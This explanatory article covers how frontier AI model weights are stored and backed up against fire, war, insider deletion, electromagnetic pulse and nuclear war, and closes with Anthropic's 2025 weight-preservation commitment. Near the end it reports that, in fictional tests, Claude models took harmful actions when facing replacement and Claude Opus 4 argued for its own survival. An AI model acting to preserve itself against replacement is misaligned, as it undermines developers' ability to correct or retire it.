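# Backing up frontier AI model weights against catastrophe

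## Model weights, backups and archives

Backing up a frontier AI model means keeping extra copies of its files so that a fault, fire, attack or wider disaster cannot permanently destroy it. A frontier model is at least as capable as the best existing models when its developer makes it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the computing that produces one, yet the result can fit on a drive the size of a paperback. This small size makes a model easy to save and also easy to steal. Leading developers disclose little about how they store these files, though some have publicly promised to keep the models they retire. Outsiders must therefore base much of what they say on general computing practice and on models whose files anyone may download.

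### What the files hold

Today's leading models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight.

Training finds the numbers. A language model starts with more or less random weights, reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training program measures how wrong the prediction was and works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose a little. Engineers call this rate of change the gradient. The program then nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error:

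new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small constant that keeps each step short. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.2, a weight of 0.5000 becomes 0.4998. The program adjusts all the weights together in this way, then repeats the process over the whole body of training text. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens over periods that can exceed 100 days. After this pre-training, developers adjust the same weights further in post-training, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers.

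When training ends, the developer saves the model's weights. They stay fixed after that, even as people talk to the model, so a finished model is easier to back up than a bank's ledger or an email service, whose data change constantly.

The size of the saved file follows from one multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the weights plus a few other learned values, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about 1 terabyte (TB), or 10¹² bytes. One trillion is realistic, since Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts have stayed near it for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish their counts, which may well be higher.

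The number of bytes per parameter is a choice. Using fewer makes the model cheaper to store and run but records each weight less precisely.

| Bytes per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (32 bits) | 4 TB | 11.2 TB |
| 2 (16 bits) | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| 1 (8 bits) | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| ½ (4 bits) | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |

The right-hand column fits a real model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a four-bit format, according to its *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run many such models, lists the same format. The formula gives about 1.4 TB, but the true figure is slightly higher because the format also stores a shared scaling factor with each small block of weights.

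Checkpoints from the middle of training are larger. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model, usually one that lets training resume after a failure. Common training methods track two running averages for every weight, and the checkpoint has to hold these as well as the weight itself. At four bytes for each of the three numbers, a trillion-parameter checkpoint is 12 TB, 12 times the size of the 1 TB model that might eventually go into service.

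### What it costs to produce them

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, give a formula for the computing cost of a run:

cost = (total operations ÷ operations a chip completes per hour) × hourly price of a chip

The middle term is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the share of that peak it reaches in practice. They assume a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 15 to 35 percent of which is reached in pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With values from the middle of both ranges, a hypothetical run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs roughly 225 million chip-hours, or 94 days on 100,000 chips, and costs about $500 million. The ends of the ranges give about $240 million and $1.1 billion, so any single cost figure for a training run should have a wide margin of error.

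Published cost estimates are similar. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's 2024 final training runs for released models cost about $500 million in total. Bengio and colleagues say that developing a leading system from scratch costs "hundreds of millions of US dollars". Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI studied 45 frontier models and found that costs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

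The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, so final runs took roughly a tenth. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

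These shares allow a rough estimate for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of that, they cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion, probably over several models. The shares come from other companies in earlier years, so the estimate indicates only the order of magnitude.

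### Why weights alone do not run

Suppose someone finds a file holding four weights, 2, −1, 0.5 and 3, and wants to feed the model the input (1, 2). Each output is the sum of a row's weights times the inputs. If the weights fill a 2×2 grid row by row, the first output is 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 and the second is 0.5×1 + 3×2 = 6.5. If they fill it column by column, the outputs are 3 and 5. The correct layout can't be determined from the four numbers alone. It is part of the architecture, the description of how the weights connect and what operations join them.

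The finder also needs the tokenizer, which holds the table that turns text into numbers. Suppose the model's builder assigned 1 to "cold" and 2 to "water". If the finder's table has these reversed, "cold water" becomes (2, 1) instead of (1, 2), and even the correct grid gives the wrong result, 3 and 4. Finally, the finder needs inference code to carry out the sums and turn the outputs back into text.

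Real models have the same dependence on a far larger scale. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compares the formats in which popular machine-learning tools save models. Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch can each save or load weights alone, in which case the user must supply the model's structure separately. Modern weight files usually label each block of numbers with a name and a shape, which would help an engineer guess the structure, but the labels do not specify the operations. Kimi K3 has 93 layers of two different kinds and a rule that picks 16 out of 896 sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 160,000 entries. Its standard loading instructions turn on a setting that allows custom code from the model's own folder to run. The software running the model must also return its earlier reasoning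 in full at each turn of a conversation, which somebody restoring it would learn only from the documentation.

Some formats pack structure and weights into one file, which seems well suited to storing a model for decades but carries a security risk. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in tools that advertise safe loading of complete models, and each flaw let a malicious file run an attacker's code on the victim's machine. Anyone who opens such a file many years later has to trust that it isn't malicious.

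### Backups, archives, replicas and escrow

A backup is a copy kept to restore a working system soon after a loss. An archive is a copy kept for the long term, and it should stay readable when the original system is gone. Different trades draw the line slightly differently. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers who run its services, distinguishes them by whether an application can load the copy back in, which is possible with a backup but not an archive. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, distinguished them by threat, with backups protecting operations against accident and neglect, and archives protecting a record against "the forces of change".

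For models, the second way of distinguishing backups from archives is more useful, since an archived model that nobody could load would have little value. For a backup, 1 TB of weights may be enough because the developer still has the code, machines and staff to use them, while an archive has to be usable without any of these. Tübingen ML Cloud's *Backup and Preservation*, a university's guide for its researchers, recommends backing up checkpoints that are expensive to reproduce. For preservation, it also recommends keeping the code, software versions, environment files and documentation, in a form that someone who never worked on the project can follow.

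A live replica is a copy in active use that the operator keeps identical to the others. Replicas put data close to users and take over when one site fails. They protect poorly against mistakes, because synchronisation can spread the damage. Google warns that a mistaken deletion will probably reach every replica before anyone can isolate the problem.

In escrow, a third party holds a copy and releases it only on set conditions. Software buyers have long used it, for instance to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes out of business. The term describes who holds a copy and when they may release it, so an archived copy can also be in escrow.

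Three cases are hard to classify under these definitions. The first is a developer that serves American users from Virginia and European users from Ireland, with the same weights in both places. If the Virginia site burns down, the Irish copy keeps the model available and the developer can copy it back, so the replica serves as a backup against fire. But if an engineer's faulty script withdraws the model everywhere, or an intruder takes over the system that manages both sites, both copies are lost. Weights are somewhat safer here than the databases Google had in mind, because they aren't constantly rewritten and damage spreads only when someone deploys or deletes a version. Even so, the Irish copy counts as a backup only against losses that the shared management system cannot cause. It may also be a compressed version, good enough for answering users but a worse starting point for further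 training.

A copy on a researcher's laptop is a stray copy rather than a backup or an archive, because nobody has checked it or written down which version it is, and no recovery plan mentions it. One terabyte fits on a good laptop, and such a copy could turn out to be the one that survives, but on most days its main effect is to give a thief another target.

The hardest case is a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the company put the full weights on Hugging Face, where users can download them and run the model on their own machines. These users have no duty to Moonshot to keep the files and may delete them at any time. The downloads also have no release conditions, so they are not escrow. Moonshot can't rely on any of these copies surviving, though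 some copies of a popular model probably will. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a November 2025 listing of the company's earlier trillion-parameter models, shows a count of about 220,000 beside one model, apparently its recent downloads. That figure can include automated and repeated downloads, and it doesn't show how many complete copies still exist. A download becomes an archive when somebody decides to keep it, with the code and instructions, and maintains it.

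### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three standard aims, all of which apply to stored models. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. The weights of a closed model must be kept secret by the developer and its chosen partners. Open weights are already public, so confidentiality no longer applies to them. Integrity means that the data stay as their owner left them, without accidental damage or tampering. Availability means that authorised people can use the data when they need them.

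A small fraction of corrupted bytes can make a file unusable. Google's engineers point out that a 2 GB file with 99.99 percent of its bytes intact contains about 200 KB of garbage, enough to ruin most programs. At the same rate, the 1 TB example would contain 100 MB of wrong numbers. A network might still produce fluent text despite some of this damage, which makes it harder to notice. The usual defence is a checksum, a short value computed from the whole file that changes if even one bit does. The checksum is best stored away from the file, because an intruder who can replace both can make them match.

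Data can be unavailable even when it is fully intact. Google's chapter describes an email provider whose users lost access to their accounts for over a week. The company announced that their mail was gone, then said days later that it could recover everything. By then many users had set up new accounts elsewhere, and for them the outage had effectively been the same as losing their mail.

An additional copy of the weights makes the model more likely to be available and gives the owner something to compare with a suspect file, but it also creates another opportunity for theft.

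### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers plan for data loss using two quantities, the recovery point (how much recent work is lost) and the recovery time (how long it takes to restore service). The University of Washington's *Data Integrity* course slides describe these as how much data an organisation can tolerate losing and how long it takes to get the data back online.

For a finished model, the recovery point hardly matters, because the weights no longer change and any faithful copy, however old, restores everything. During training, it determines how much paid-for computing is lost. The hypothetical run described earlier costs $500 million over 94 days, or a little over $5 million a day. If the developer saves a checkpoint on site every hour and sends one to a distant site every night, a broken machine sets the run back by at most an hour, worth about $220,000. If the whole site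 is destroyed, the developer loses up to a day's progress and faces the far larger problem of finding another 100,000 chips.

Recovery starts with transferring the files. At full speed, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries 1 TB in about 13 minutes, and a 1-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, so transfer is rarely the main delay for a company whose data centres are intact. Decrypting the copy, checking it and loading it onto suitable hardware all take longer, and after a large disaster that hardware may be unavailable. Archives can tolerate more delay than backups. Google gives the example of old financial records needed for an audit, where a week to retrieve them may be acceptable, while a backup of a live service must be restored much sooner.

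### Three kinds of loss

"Losing a model" can mean different things. The simplest is losing the files, when every copy of the weights is gone or damaged beyond repair. If the developer still has its code, training data, staff and chips, it can train the model again. Going by OpenAI's 2024 figures, it would pay for a final training run and not the whole $5 billion research programme, because the experiments have already shown what works. The new model would be similar but not identical, because random starting values and the order of the data affect the result, and some of the old model's particular behaviours would be lost.

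Weights can survive even if nobody can run them, because the tokenizer is missing, the inference code no longer works on any available machine, or there is no power. More copies of the weights do not help in these cases. If the weights are strongly encrypted and every copy of the decryption key is lost, the weights are lost too, even though the encrypted bytes are still on the disk.

The ability to recreate a model can disappear while the model is still running. It depends on training code, data, people who know which methods failed, and advanced chips, nearly all of which come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Outsiders who have the weights seldom have the training recipe. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI examined, 80 were released without their training code. Competitors might still build something comparable for less than the original cost, since they would know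 what was possible and could learn from a surviving model's outputs. Denain and Wu looked for this saving at the three companies they studied, but the evidence was inconclusive.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and some of its training tools, but it has not disclosed the training data. If the company closed and its data were lost, people with a complete download and enough hardware could keep running K3 for years, but they could not retrain it on the same data.

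## How weights could be lost and how separate copies protect them

A second copy of a model's weights helps only if the event that destroys the first copy cannot reach the second. A worn-out drive affects one machine, a fire can destroy a building, and a war can threaten every data centre in a country. The table lists the main hazards roughly by how large an area they can affect. The rows on fire and military attack draw on real disasters. The rows on electromagnetic pulse, solar storms and nuclear war draw on general physics, because apparently no developer has published a test of its stored weights against them.

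| Hazard | Reach | Distance needed between copies | Storage likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk or machine failure | One drive or server | None | Any second drive |
| Fire or flood | A room, a building or a campus | Separate sites, outside the same flood plain | Any medium at the other site |
| Deletion by an insider or intruder | Everything the misused account controls | Distance does not help | Offline copies, or copies that other people control |
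| Military attack | Many sites in a country or region | Outside the war zone | Any medium outside it; perhaps underground storage inside it |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Up to about 2,200 km for a burst at 400 km | Another continent | Optical discs, tape, unplugged drives in closed metal boxes |
| Severe solar storm | Worldwide, usually worst at high latitudes | Distance helps little | Nearly all media, though the power may fail |
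| Nuclear war | Targets across several countries | Far from any likely target | Media in remote or deep underground sites |

### Failed machines and routine checkpoints

Drives in large data centres fail often. At a typical failure rate of 1% a year, a system with 2,880 drives loses one about every 13 days. Operators usually write everything to at least two drives and replace any that break.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a storage system from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its 180 storage servers hold a total of 2,880 solid-state drives and share a network with 10,000 NVIDIA graphics chips. The system copies each chunk of data along a chain of drives, and a write is complete only when every drive in the chain has the chunk. Any of those drives can then supply it.

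Mirrored drives are not enough for training, because one broken chip can stop hundreds of others working on the same model. DeepSeek therefore saves a checkpoint about every five minutes. The machines copy the model's parameters and running averages from the graphics chips into ordinary memory so the chips can keep training. Software then splits the data into chunks and sends them to the storage servers at more than 10 gigabytes a second per machine. It also records where each block of numbers is in the checkpoint, which speeds up a restart. Saving and loading each take a few seconds.

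At that speed, 100 machines could write the 12 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model in about 11 seconds, if the storage servers kept up. After a hardware failure, DeepSeek loses only the last five minutes of work. In the hypothetical $500 million training run, five minutes of computing costs about $18,500.

DeepSeek's checkpoint system protects against broken chips, machines and drives. But it writes its checkpoints to drives on the cluster's network, so a fire, a missile or an administrator's mistaken command could destroy the checkpoints and the machines together. DeepSeek may well keep further copies elsewhere, though the checkpoint system would not need them.

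Mirroring also cannot repair a checkpoint that was already wrong when it was saved. An and colleagues report computing errors and memory faults that the chips' error correction missed. Some of these made the model's error rise sharply during training, and some runs never stabilized again. A checkpoint saved after such a fault preserves the damage, and the storage system copies it to every drive in the chain. The developer then needs a checkpoint from before the fault.

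A 94-day training run that saves a 12 TB checkpoint every five minutes produces about 27,000 checkpoints. Together they take up about 325,000 TB, roughly 14 times the capacity of DeepSeek's storage system, which is too much to keep. Keeping one a day would take about 1,100 TB, which is manageable, and sending those daily copies to another site would protect against the loss of the whole cluster.

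### Fire at a single site

On 26 September 2025, a fire started while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses many of the South Korean government's computer systems. It burned for nearly 22 hours, destroyed 96 systems in one computer room and stopped hundreds more. Officials first counted 647 affected systems and later revised the count to 709. The public lost access to services ranging from mobile identity cards to the website for reserving cremations.

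The worst loss was G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that all 858 TB were lost because the government had never backed them up. An Interior Ministry official explained that G-Drive, unlike the other systems, was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work there. Final reports probably survived, because officials also filed them in a separate approval system.

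The same article counts 125,000 actual users, while Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) puts the number of civil servants who lost files at about 191,000. The second article also cites data from a member of parliament's office showing that only 28 of the centre's 647 systems had a standby server ready to take over, and none of those 28 was among the 96 that burned. Only 352 of the 647 had a remote backup.

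Those backups limited the permanent damage. A month after the fire, the agency's director said in Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored* that, apart from G-Drive, the only substantial loss was backup data for the day of the fire. Restoring the systems took far longer. Engineers had restored 110 of them after a week and 631 after five weeks, and the last three came back on 29 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. For most systems, the recovery point was about a day and the recovery time was up to three months.

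South Korea finished building a disaster-recovery centre at Gongju in May 2023, but it had not opened when the fire broke out. Critics in Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints* argued that a working Gongju centre would have reduced the damage. Asia Business Daily's *Gongju Center, Intended as Backup for Daejeon* casts doubt on this, reporting that the centre lacked a recovery system and could have held only partial backups. On that account, opening the centre on time would have made little difference, because a second site protects only the data copied to it.

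Model weights are much easier to protect than G-Drive was. G-Drive's size, 858 TB, deterred officials from backing it up, but the same space would hold more than 800 copies of a 1 TB model. Size is therefore no obstacle to backing up a finished model, though it could be for a developer's training data and intermediate checkpoints.

An earlier fire in Strasbourg showed that copies in neighbouring buildings can offer little protection. On 10 March 2021, a fire that began in a power room destroyed SBG2, a five-storey data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud (Computer Weekly, 2021). The official French investigation could not establish the cause, though Data Center Dynamics reports that sensors had recorded high moisture near an electrical inverter in the hour before. None of the site's five buildings had automatic extinguishers, according to BTW Media. The fire damaged four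 of the twelve rooms in the building next door, and the operators cut power to two other buildings that had not burned.

About 3.6 million websites were affected, according to a blog post by Voss that draws on the official investigation. Some services took weeks to return. Customers whose only copy of their data was at the site lost it permanently, while those with copies elsewhere could restore it. The travel company Kiwi.com kept running throughout, according to ScyllaDB (2021), which supplied its database and had an interest in publicising this.

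Customers may also not know whether a backup of their data exists. Business Standard's *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears* describes a June 2026 fire that the operator said affected a single hall. One client, Matrix Cellular, feared losing more than 20 years of records. "If there is a backup it should have been restored by now," its chief executive said 20 days later. A developer that rents storage needs to know exactly which copies the provider makes, and should try restoring one before it has to.

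All three fires began in or near equipment that supplies backup power. Officials traced the Delhi and Daejeon fires to lithium batteries, and the Strasbourg fire started among inverters and lead batteries. Data centres need this equipment to keep running when the grid fails, so any building that holds a live copy of a model probably has some.

Protecting against floods requires the same separation between sites. The second copy should also be on higher ground or in a different river basin, because a river can flood two buildings many kilometres apart.

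### Deletion by an insider or intruder

Keeping copies of a model's weights far apart doesn't protect them from deletion if one account manages them all, as with the Virginia and Ireland sites described earlier. An angry employee with access to that account, or an intruder who has stolen its password, could delete every copy remotely in minutes.

Encryption can add another weak point. If one key protects all the copies and the developer keeps it in one place, an attacker needs to destroy only the key to make every copy unreadable. Engineers destroy keys this way when they retire old disks, and call it cryptographic erasure.

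Tampering is harder to notice than deletion. If an intruder alters some of the weights, the backup software may replace the good copy with the altered one. If the developer keeps old versions for 30 days and nobody notices the change for 40, no clean copy is left. The developer can prevent this by writing finished weights to storage that does not allow changes and checking later copies against the original checksum.

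An offline copy also survives an attacker who controls the network. The Daejeon agency said it backed up most of its important data online every day and offline at the end of each month. A month-old copy would be a serious problem for a tax database, but it would fully restore a finished model. Whoever looks after the offline copy should not also be able to delete the online copies, or one insider could still destroy everything.

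Changing copies at different times also helps protect them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, updates its software at different times in different groups of data centres so that a faulty update does not break them all at once. A developer could do the same with any script that moves, re-encrypts or deletes weights, by running it on one copy, checking the result, and waiting before running it on the next.

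### Military attack on data centres

AWS divides its service into regions, and each region into availability zones, which are one or more data centres with separate power and cooling. Customers can keep copies in several zones of one region. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones are up to about 100 km apart, and AWS designs them so that no single power failure, water shortage, fibre cut, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood should hit two at once, but it does not list war among these events.

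The zones are kept fairly close together to limit the delay between them. Many databases write each change to two zones before confirming it, so that neither copy falls behind. Light covers about 200 km of glass fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip between sites 100 km apart takes at least a millisecond. Peter DeSantis, a senior AWS executive, has said that the company aims for roughly a millisecond and that distance brings diminishing returns "after a handful of miles", Data Center Dynamics reported.

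That reasoning works for fires, but it failed in the Gulf in 2026. In early March, Iran retaliated for US and Israeli attacks by striking Gulf states that host American bases. Drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates, and one that came down near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026), and water from firefighting did further damage. The two UAE sites were in two of the region's three zones, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, and AWS advised customers to recover from backups in other regions.

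A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). The company said in a notice that the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). A customer who followed ordinary good practice by spreading copies across Bahrain's zones could still have lost all of them.

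Most customers nevertheless kept their data. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes AWS as saying that they had resumed operations in other regions "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible". AWS had urged customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed, several weeks before the second did. In the notices quoted in the press, AWS did not say how much data was lost or whether it included any AI models.

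A developer could easily have avoided this kind of loss for a finished model. Copies of fixed weights don't need to be within a millisecond of each other, and the developer has to send them to another continent only once per model. A training run in progress is harder to protect because the latest checkpoint is always new and the chips may be in the war zone.

Spreading copies among different companies may not help either if an attacker targets all of them. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, including large American technology companies and the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). If two of those companies each held a copy in the same Gulf state, both copies would face much the same danger.

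The UAE is considering changes to a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, including spreading it across the country, placing parts underground and using blast-resistant construction. Spreading it out would make it harder to destroy everything in one strike, and thick cover would stop smaller weapons. A long campaign could still reach copies anywhere in the country, but not a copy on another continent.

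### Electromagnetic pulse, solar storms and nuclear war

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere can damage electronics across a continent without destroying buildings. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and as these electrons curve through the Earth's magnetic field they emit a pulse of radio energy lasting less than a millionth of a second. The pulse can burn out cables and circuits by inducing voltages in them. In 1962, an American test about 400 km above the Pacific disabled some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away.

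The pulse reaches as far as the horizon seen from the explosion. With R for the Earth's radius and h for the height of the burst, the distance along the ground is

reach = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

A burst at a height of 400 km would reach about 2,200 km along the ground in every direction. Over the middle of the United States, it would cover nearly all of the mainland, including Virginia and Oregon, but a copy in Ireland would be out of range.

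Whether a copy inside that area survives depends on its medium. Engineers often design for an electromagnetic pulse with a peak electric field of 50,000 volts per metre. Dividing by the speed of light gives a magnetic field of about 0.00017 tesla, roughly three times the Earth's. Erasing modern data tape takes a field around a thousand times as strong as the pulse's, so the data on a tape, or on the platters of a hard drive, should survive. The electronics that read them might not, so an archive needs a protected tape drive as well as the tape. Optical discs have no circuits to damage. Solid-state drives store data in chips and are more exposed, especially when plugged into a machine with long cables. Unplugging a drive and shutting it in a closed metal box removes most of the danger.

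In a severe solar storm, charged particles from the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field over minutes and hours, which drives currents through conductors hundreds of kilometres long, such as power lines. These currents can overheat transformers. In March 1989, a storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A drive or tape is much too small to collect a dangerous current, so the weights should survive. A long blackout could still stop anyone from using them, and some storage media slowly lose data when left without power.

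In a nuclear war, the distance needed between copies depends mostly on where the weapons are aimed. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of a weapon's energy, so a weapon eight times as powerful wrecks buildings out to only twice the distance. A one-megaton weapon exploding in the air flattens most ordinary houses out to about 7 km, and fires can spread further. A copy 100 km away would survive that explosion, but a major war could involve hundreds or thousands of weapons aimed at military bases, cities, power stations and industry. Data centres in Virginia and California could both be near targets, even though they are nearly 4,000 km apart.

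In a nuclear war, a copy in a small town with no military value, or in a country outside the war, would be more likely to survive than one in a stronger building beside a target. Deep underground storage would help protect copies from nearby explosions and electromagnetic pulses. Radioactive fallout does little damage to tape or optical discs, but it could keep people away from them for weeks.

### The arithmetic of total loss

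These hazards can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose a developer has n copies, each with a probability p of being lost in a given year for reasons that affect it alone, such as a local fire. Let c be the yearly probability of an event that destroys all the copies at once. Either that event happens, with probability c, or it does not, and all n copies fail separately. The chance of losing the model is

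P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

Take p = 1 percent and c = 0.1 percent. These are illustrative values, since nobody has published reliable rates for model weights.

| Copies | Chance that all fail separately (pⁿ) | Total chance of loss (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.099% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.110% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

The second copy cuts the risk by about 90 percent. With three copies, c accounts for 99.9 percent of the remaining risk, and a fourth copy exposed to the same events removes only about one chance in a million. Halving c would reduce the risk about 500 times as much. If c stays the same for 30 years, the chance of losing the model in that time is about 3 percent, however many such copies the developer adds.

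The formula assumes that a copy lost in January is still missing in December. If staff check every copy weekly and replace any that fail, the model is lost only if all three fail in about the same week. This makes the separate-failure term roughly 2,700 times smaller (52 × 52) but doesn't change c.

The risks to the copies also have to be independent. If two data centres in Bahrain each had a 1 percent yearly chance of being lost, and those risks were independent, the chance of losing both in one year would be 1 in 10,000. But once a war had begun and the first had been hit, the chance of losing the second was clearly much higher than 1 percent.

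The most useful change is to put at least one copy where the common event cannot reach it. If m of the n copies are out of its reach, the formula becomes

P = c × pᵐ + (1 − c)pⁿ

If one of three copies is out of reach of the common event, that event destroys the other two, and the model is lost only if the remaining copy also fails that year. The total annual chance of losing the model falls from 0.1001 percent with all three within reach to about 0.0011 percent, roughly 90 times lower. Putting two of the three out of reach lowers it to about 0.0001 percent.

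### What "geographically separated" has to mean

The figure for c is the sum of several risks, and distance protects against only some of them. Suppose the 0.1 percent consists of a 0.06 percent chance of somebody misusing an account that controls every copy, a 0.03 percent chance of a war reaching the country that holds them all, and a 0.01 percent chance of a pulse over the continent. Moving one copy overseas protects it from the war and the pulse, but the 0.06 percent remains because the same account still controls it. Putting one copy offline, with its own key and a different team in charge, protects it from the misused account, but if it stays in the same country, the 0.04 percent from war and pulse remains. A single copy that is both overseas and under separate control is protected from all three.

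"Geographically separated" should therefore mean that no single foreseeable event can destroy every copy, regardless of distance. A fire would not destroy copies in two AWS zones 50 km apart, but a regional war could. Copies in Virginia and Ireland are protected against a regional war or an electromagnetic pulse over North America, but an administrator with access to both could delete them, and a nuclear war between Russia and NATO countries might destroy both.

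A stronger arrangement for a finished model might have a working copy in Virginia, a second with another cloud provider in Ireland, and a third on tape in rural New Zealand. The tape would sit in a closed metal container with a drive to read it, and a separate team would hold its key. The developer would also need to keep the code, tokenizer and instructions with the tape, and a second copy of the key at a different protected site. Each extra location gives a thief another place to try, so the developer gains more from three carefully chosen locations than from ten similar ones.

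## What developers and public archives have promised to keep

No leading developer has publicly described storing its weights that way. Anthropic has promised to keep its old models, OpenAI's chief executive has said something similar about one of its models, and several companies have released weights that anyone may save. These statements concern whether copies will exist and contain almost no information about how well the copies would survive.

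### Anthropic's commitment of November 2025

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant use inside the company from then on. It promised to keep them for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025).

The promise matters because Anthropic withdraws models quickly. It deprecates a model, giving customers a date when it will stop working, and later retires it, after which requests to it fail. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 20 retired versions, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4 had lasted about 13 months.

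Anthropic calls the promise "small and low-cost", and rough arithmetic supports this. If each of the 20 retired versions takes up 1 TB, which is a guess because the company does not publish sizes, they would all fit on one large hard drive. Ordinary cloud storage, at about $23 per terabyte a month, would cost roughly $5,500 a year.

Keeping the same models available to users would cost far more, because the weights must sit in the memory of working chips. A 1 TB model needs at least eight chips with 141 GB of memory each. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, running eight chips all year costs between $105,000 and $210,000, and those chips could serve only a limited number of people. Twenty models would need at least twenty such groups. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number.

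Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights, the first of which is safety. In some fictional test scenarios, Claude models took harmful actions when they were going to be replaced by a newer model and had no acceptable way to object. Claude Opus 4 mostly argued for its own survival by ethical means, particularly if the replacement did not share its values, but it behaved worse when it had no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to act this way if retirement no longer means deletion. It also trains them to respond better to the prospect of retirement. The announcement includes no test of whether the promise has changed any model's behaviour.

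Anthropic also mentions users who value a particular model, and researchers who want to compare old models with new ones. Its last reason, which it describes as the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Users and researchers need a model that runs, while the concerns about safety and welfare require only that the weights still exist and that somebody could run them again. None of these four reasons involves fire, war or the loss of a data centre, and a single copy would satisfy them all in an ordinary year. That probably explains why the announcement doesn't mention disasters.

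Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model it deprecates and store the report with the weights. Staff interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it states about future models. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic acted on both requests but does not promise to do so in general. Such a report would give an archivist a useful description of how the model talked, but it would not replace a set of test questions with recorded answers, which a restorer could use to check that a revived copy behaves as it did before.

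### What the commitment leaves out

Anthropic has not said how many copies it keeps, where they are, whether any is offline, who holds the keys, or how often anyone checks the files. One copy and three well-placed copies would both fulfil the promise, but by the arithmetic in the previous section, the yearly chance of losing the model would be about 1,000 times higher with one copy.

Developers have some reason to keep the details of their backups secret, since a published address would help a thief. But they could disclose a minimum standard without giving addresses, such as keeping at least three copies on two continents and testing one every year. No leading developer appears to have disclosed such a standard.

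Anthropic's promise also covers only the weights and the report, not the architecture, tokenizer or inference code. Anthropic probably keeps these too, since it would need them to make a past model available again, which it says it hopes to do. But it has not committed to keeping them in working order.

Anthropic's promise does not define "significant" internal use, so a model that only a few researchers ran may not be covered. Most training checkpoints would not be covered either. The promise does seem to cover the 12 versions that had retired by November 2025, since the company had released all of them publicly. *Model deprecations* gives their retirement dates but does not show whether their files are in storage.

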